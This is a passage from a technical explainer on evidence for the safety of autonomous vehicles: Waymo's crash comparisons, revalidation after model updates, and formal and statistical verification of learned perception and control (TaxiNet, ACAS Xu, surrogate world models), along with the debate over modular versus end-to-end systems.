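| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

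Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, and exclude motorways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The human benchmark differs greatly by location, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The table counts crashes regardless of fault. This avoids arguments about blame, but it makes the figures a poor measure of the driving system alone. The rear-end crashes, for example, include any in which another driver ran into a stopped Waymo car.

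Waymo raises the human injury figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments. There were only three serious crashes, so even if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

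This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than average human driving on the same kinds of street. It does not show how the cars would do elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Average human driving is also an easier benchmark to beat than the UN's competent and careful driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

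The figures cover the whole service, including the maps, the remote assistants and the decisions about where to operate, so they cannot show how much of the result comes from learned perception or learned planning. They also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. Waymo uses the comparison to check past performance and a separate safety case to decide whether a system is ready.

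### What remains true after an update

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. According to a summary of work in the UN's group on AI, published by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version that the manufacturer has to validate and assess again. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training and changes, which could avoid a new approval for every model update. Safety would then depend heavily on the company's own tests.

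Comparing two editions of Waymo's data gives a rough idea of how its updates have affected safety. Waymo had about 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, or 0.71 per million. The next 100.6 million miles added about 61, or 0.61 per million. (The later total includes Atlanta, which the earlier one left out.) The number of serious crashes stayed at three, although Waymo may still be waiting for police reports on recent ones. So there is no sign that updates have made the cars more likely to injure people. But these figures would not have revealed the school-bus fault, which arrived with an update.

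A fleet as large as Waymo's can test a new version fairly quickly for common crashes, but not for deaths. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the four cities that both editions cover. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would have an 85% chance of detecting the increase after 15 million miles, or about a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. To test for deaths, driving RAND's 275 million miles with one version would take about 18 months. A company with a hundredth of Waymo's fleet would need more than eight years to drive even the 15 million miles.

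Near misses could give an earlier warning. The European Commission tested two possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83. Regulators would still need to check that these indicators work for a new learned driving system, which may make different mistakes.

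Before a release, the company has to rely on tests and on an argument that the new version resembles the old one. Suppose developers of a modular system retrain only the pedestrian detector. They can test it again on labelled images, and earlier tests of the planner with correct object lists remain valid because the planner has not changed. The old crash record is weaker evidence about the new version, because it came from the planner working with the old detector's errors. A new detector might find more pedestrians but estimate their speeds less steadily, which could make the car brake for people who are standing still. The developers therefore also need closed-loop tests of the whole system, although they can concentrate on the effects of the new detector.

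Retraining a system whose perception and planning were trained jointly can change both. Training it on more examples of pedestrians at dusk might also alter how it turns left in daylight. Earlier tests of its internal features may no longer apply. Developers can rerun every scenario they have, but they have less reason to assume that other situations are unaffected.

Freezing most of a network's weights limits what training can change, but the network's behaviour can still change a lot. Gao and colleagues greatly improved one network's turns by retraining a small share of its weights, and an update of the same size could also make a car's driving worse.

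## Does the split make a system easier to assure?

Retraining a jointly trained system can change its perception and its planning at the same time, which is one reason to keep them separate. There is also a more ambitious argument for dividing a system, which runs in four steps:

1. Engineers can write a requirement for perception and check that perception meets it.
2. They can show that planning and vehicle control are safe whenever perception meets that requirement.
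3. Evidence about the parts combines into evidence about the whole vehicle.
4. A divided system therefore needs less evidence than an end-to-end one.

### Average accuracy is not a requirement

Developers can write checkable requirements for perception, such as a range and a time limit for detecting pedestrians, but they usually publish an average such as mAP, which treats all errors of the same size alike. If the back of a lorry is 20 metres ahead, a detector that puts it at 21 metres and one that puts it at 19 are both wrong by a metre, but only the first error can make the car brake too late.

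In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a score that reflects this difference. The score rises with the share of the object that the predicted box covers as seen from the car, and it falls if the box is farther away than the object, but not if it is nearer. They combined it with NDS, the nuScenes score, and compared detectors' scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for the combined score. Squaring these suggests that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and the combined score for about 86%. Liao and colleagues were testing a score they had designed, so an independent comparison would be useful.

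*EPSM* (2025) makes a similar objection to precision and recall. It scores object detection and lane detection together because errors in one can affect how much errors in the other matter. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the harm from a given probability of perception failure also depended on speed and location. It was greater on the open road than at a junction when the car was driving fast, and the reverse was true at low speed.

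A useful requirement must therefore specify which errors are tolerable in which situation. That depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses perception's output, so engineers cannot write the requirement by looking at perception alone.

### TaxiNet and its controller

Boeing's experimental taxiing system shows how engineers can derive such a requirement. A camera on the right wing films the taxiway, and a network called TaxiNet uses the images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the line. A handwritten controller then turns the two estimates into a steering angle, as *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) explains.

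Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed this system with assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a property of a system one part at a time:

- if the controller and aircraft are safe whenever perception satisfies assumption *A*,
- and perception satisfies *A*,
- then the whole system is safe.

"Safe" here means staying within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues left the camera and network out of the model and let the estimates take any value, however wrong. To keep the number of cases finite, they divided the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, and the heading into left, straight and right. For each of the nine possible estimates, the controller gives a command to go straight, turn left or turn right.

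Software then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every estimate that could lead to one. Ruling out only those estimates gives the weakest assumption, which is the least that perception must do to keep the aircraft safe. The table follows from their model. The cases on the left side of the taxiway mirror those on the right.

| Aircraft's true state | Commands that keep it safe | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
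|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre, heading right | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right band, straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right band, heading right | Left only | 3 |

An aircraft in the right band and heading right must turn left immediately. The network's estimate of this state can be correct, or it can be "right band, straight" or "centre, heading right", because the controller turns left in all three cases. Any of the other six estimates takes the aircraft past a limit. The requirement is therefore less strict than requiring every estimate to be correct, but it is much stricter at the edge of the taxiway than in the middle.

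With perfect perception, the controller keeps the model out of unsafe states. This supports step 2, at least for a simplified aircraft that moves one band at a time. The three-band model is too coarse to check Boeing's main requirement, staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline, because its centre band is 5.4 metres wide. A version with 101 bands took 82 seconds to analyse.

Perception still has to satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues say that checking this formally is infeasible. TaxiNet has 24 layers, and nobody can mathematically describe every image the camera might record. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers the same kind of assumption for camera-based landing. These assumptions specify what perception must achieve, but engineers still have to find evidence that it does.

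### A learned decision with a proof

Learned control can be easier to prove properties about than learned perception, even though it is much rarer. The collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, choose a manoeuvre, and researchers have proved some of their properties mathematically.

Each of the early ACAS Xu networks took a few numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and the speeds of both aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

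Such a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. It can do so because the networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and computes

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5) and *y* = 0.4 + *a* − *b*.

The property to prove is that *y* is always positive. Taken separately, *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.5, so *y* might be as low as 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1. These bounds are too loose to prove the property, so the program splits the problem at *x* = 0.5. Below that, *b* is 0 and *y* is at least 0.4. Above it, *a* is at least 0.5 and *b* is at most 0.5, so *y* is also at least 0.4. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

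Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases. The early ACAS Xu networks had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A good program eliminates most of them in large groups, but the computation Reluplex needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network, as Christensen and colleagues note. They also cite a comparison of several methods for collision avoidance, which found that none both scales to large problems and always reaches an answer.

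The proofs cover only ten specified properties and assume that the measured distance and bearing are correct. They do not show that the advice is right in every encounter, although later researchers proved that simplified versions of the system keep the aircraft apart over time.

Even so, the networks show that engineers can prove that a learned component meets its requirements if it has few inputs and they can state the requirements in terms of those inputs. A learned planner that receives ten million bird's-eye-view features would be much harder to verify, although it does the same kind of job.

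### Proofs about camera images

An image network has many inputs, and nobody can write its specification in terms of pixels. A proof about a whole vehicle can avoid this problem by stating the requirement in physical terms, for example that the car stops before the obstacle. But *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that every component, including the camera, must then be analyzable. Researchers therefore replace the camera in the proof with a second network, a surrogate that generates an image for each position of the vehicle.

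*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the most advanced results so far. Perception and control are both learned in its test case, where a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how hard to brake.

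They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their software first simulated many starts to look for a crash. If it found none, it calculated bounds on the images the surrogate could produce, then on the distance estimates, the braking, and the car's next position and speed, step by step for about 12 seconds. If the bounds were too loose, it split the cell or worked backwards from a crash. With greyscale images, it proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. In some of those 3,464, the car may start too fast and too close for any controller to stop it. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided.

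The calculation took 1,043 hours (about 43 days) on a data-centre graphics processor. For colour images, the software had decided just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours. Each of these colour images contains 3,072 numbers, whereas an image from a two-megapixel car camera contains about 6 million.

More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared ways of estimating the distance, giving each about ten hours of computing. The software verified 120 cells with a small conventional image network, but only 10 with a larger network that used attention, the kind of weighting behind UniAD's queries. The larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

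The guarantee covers only the surrogate's images, not those of a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained a surrogate on simulated images with varied lighting and weather, and it reproduced unseen simulated images better than earlier surrogates did. There is no proof that it matches a physical camera, so the guarantee doesn't cover a smudge on the lens unless the surrogate includes smudges.

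### Small errors that last

Without a proof about perception, engineers have to rely on tests, which usually measure how large or how frequent perception errors are. Step 3 then depends on how those errors add up while the vehicle is moving.

Take the lane-keeping car described earlier, travelling at 20 m/s, and suppose its perception misjudges its sideways position by *e*. With the same gains as before, the car's distance *y* from the lane centre follows

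*y*″ + 2*y*′ + *y* = −*e*.

Once the effect of the starting position has faded, *y* is a weighted average of the errors over the last few seconds, with the sign reversed. If no error ever exceeds 30 centimetres, neither can the average, so the car stays within 30 centimetres of the centre. A bound on perception error can support proofs for more complicated vehicles too. But *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that a worst-case bound may need strong assumptions. It instead uses conformal prediction, the method used to enlarge the runway boxes, to get bounds that hold with high probability.

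The typical size of an error is much less informative on its own. Every row below has the same typical error, a standard deviation of 30 centimetres.

| How long an error lasts | Typical distance from the lane centre |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a second, then an unrelated error | 5 cm |
| About a second | 18 cm |
| The whole drive | 30 cm |

A test on separate images would give all three systems the same score. Brief errors mostly cancel before the car can respond, while a lasting error moves the car by the full amount of the error.

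Lasting errors can also take the vehicle to places where perception works less well. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images, with the taxiway divided into five bands. The network chose the correct band for 84% of images from the centre, but for only 25% from the far left and 36% from the far right. They suggest the network had trained mainly on images from aircraft following the centreline. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared a TaxiNet system with one that had perfect perception, and found that the vision module caused extra failures mainly near the runway's edges.

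Păsăreanu and colleagues used their test results to replace the camera and network with a table of probabilities, such as a 30% chance that the network reports a straight heading as a left one. Software can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. The method works for a network of any size, but it assumes that conditions match the test images and that each new image is an independent sample.

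The three-band model shows how much the independence assumption matters. An aircraft that starts at the centre, pointing straight, has a 34% chance of a wrong turn at the first step. It passes a limit at the second step only if another error stops it from correcting the turn. With independent errors, the chance of both is 7.7%. If the first estimate simply persists, because the same shadow is still in view, the controller repeats the wrong turn and the aircraft always passes a limit. The chance is then the full 34%, although the network is no less accurate on any single image. (The real risk would be lower in both cases, because in this model each turn moves the aircraft by a third of the taxiway's width.)

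Lighting is one cause of lasting errors. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues separated TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the images gave 31%, which overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark. The order of the lighting also mattered, since 20 dark steps followed by 20 bright ones gave 37%, and the reverse gave 32%.

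Watson and colleagues also show when evidence from separate stretches does combine. If a stretch fails with probability at most *ε* from any start that meets some condition, and always hands over to the next stretch in a state that meets the same condition, the probability of failure over *k* stretches is at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

With *ε* = 0.001 and 100 stretches, that is 9.5%. The calculation is valid only if the condition at the handover holds. Evidence about parts can be combined only if someone shows that each part leaves the vehicle in a state that the evidence for the next part covers.

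### How many examples does a divided system need?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, give the best-known mathematical case for step 4. Both worked at Mobileye, whose safety rules for following distance appeared earlier. By "semantic abstraction" they mean dividing a system into modules with a clear meaning, such as detecting vehicles. The modules may be learned.

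They start from the same relationship as the 3/*p* rule, in which a tester needs more examples when an end-to-end system has to meet a lower failure rate. They expect training to need far more examples than testing.

In a divided system, a crash may require several things to go wrong together. The camera has to miss a vehicle, for example, the radar has to miss it too, and the vehicle has to be in a dangerous position. Suppose that the earlier events make each one at most *c* times as likely as it is on its own. For *T* events with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the probability that all of them happen is at most

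*c*ᵀ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ.

With three events, each with a probability of one in a million, and *c* = 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers need only a few million examples to check each probability, but more than 10¹⁸ to test the combined rate directly. Checking the probabilities separately therefore reduces the testing needed if *c* is close to 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a system is, if anything, less likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position, because the vehicle is then close and easy to see. TaxiNet is a counterexample. Its position estimates were wrong about twice as often as average at the far left of the taxiway, where the aircraft has the least room for error. An overturned lorry across the lane is also both dangerous and unlike most vehicles in the training data.

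Correlated failures can make *c* far greater than 2, as in the earlier example of a vote among three sensing systems. If each detector fails once in a million examples and the correlation is again 0.01, one failure raises the next detector's chance of failing to about 1%, so *c* is about 10,000. For three detectors, the combined probability is about 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰, or 75 million times the limit above. Testing the modules separately can't measure *c*, which depends on how often they fail together.

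For the system as a whole, the 2016 result is

P(failure) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(failure when every module works).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the last term is close to zero and give a burst tyre as an example. But the term also includes every hazard that nobody assigned to a module. Uber's prediction software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and a test against its own specification would not have revealed the omission. To show by testing that the last term is below one in a billion, engineers would have to run the whole system through about 3 billion examples, just as they would with an end-to-end system. So the split reduces testing only for hazards that somebody has identified, and step 4 does not follow for the system as a whole.

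### Joint training and whole-system tests

Later theory suggests that end-to-end training can need more data, but the gap is much smaller than the exponential one Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe. The theory concerns models that repeat one learned step many times, as language models do when they reason, so it applies to driving only by analogy. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of training examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain of steps if the examples show every intermediate step, but can grow in proportion to the length if they show only the final answer.

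*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that end-to-end learning can also be easier, in an extreme case where the final answer is the same whatever the intermediate step produces. Similarly, a car has to stop whether the object in its lane is a sofa or a refrigerator, so training it to tell them apart may be wasted effort.

A jointly trained system can also have labels for its intermediate steps. Liao and colleagues took SparseDrive, a research model that trains detection, prediction and planning together, and added a penalty for detection errors on the side of an object nearest the car. Over ten training runs, this lowered the average collision rate on nuScenes from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard detection score fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. The test did not measure closed-loop driving, but it showed that developers can set a safety target for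 perception without separating it from planning.

Maintenance is another argument for joint training. Waymo says that specialised modules turned into "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Each connection between modules needs its own assumptions about the data it carries, and the number of possible connections rises from three with three modules to 190 with twenty.

Tests of the complete vehicle include all these connections, so they can reveal correlated errors and forgotten hazards even if nobody listed them beforehand. Developers of divided systems therefore need these tests too. But the tests find rare failures slowly, as the mileage calculations showed.

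### What a split still offers

Even if a divided system needs as much evidence in total, its parts help engineers locate faults. Păsăreanu and colleagues could check TaxiNet's controller with perfect perception, so any failure at that stage would have come from the controller or the model of the aircraft. Look's planner experiment did the reverse, keeping the perception and changing the planner. Developers can do this with a jointly trained system only if it has an interface where they can substitute correct values.

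A stable interface also limits how much work engineers have to repeat after a change. TaxiNet's weakest assumption depends on the controller and the aircraft but not on the network. If Boeing retrained the network, the proof about the controller would still hold, and engineers would only have to test the new network's estimates against the same assumption. If Boeing changed the controller, software could derive a new assumption in seconds or minutes. Engineers could then reuse the recorded estimates, though they would need new images if the new controller took the aircraft to places the old one avoided. In either case, they would need some tests of the complete system.

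Readable estimates also allow independent checks during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned a version of the assumption into a run-time monitor that needs only the network's estimates, and confirmed that the monitored model never breaks either safety limit. Since the monitor doesn't know the aircraft's true position, it has to reject some sequences of estimates that would have been harmless. The probability that it intervenes approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly with a more accurate network. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop when the monitor intervenes, but one about to land needs another way to continue safely.
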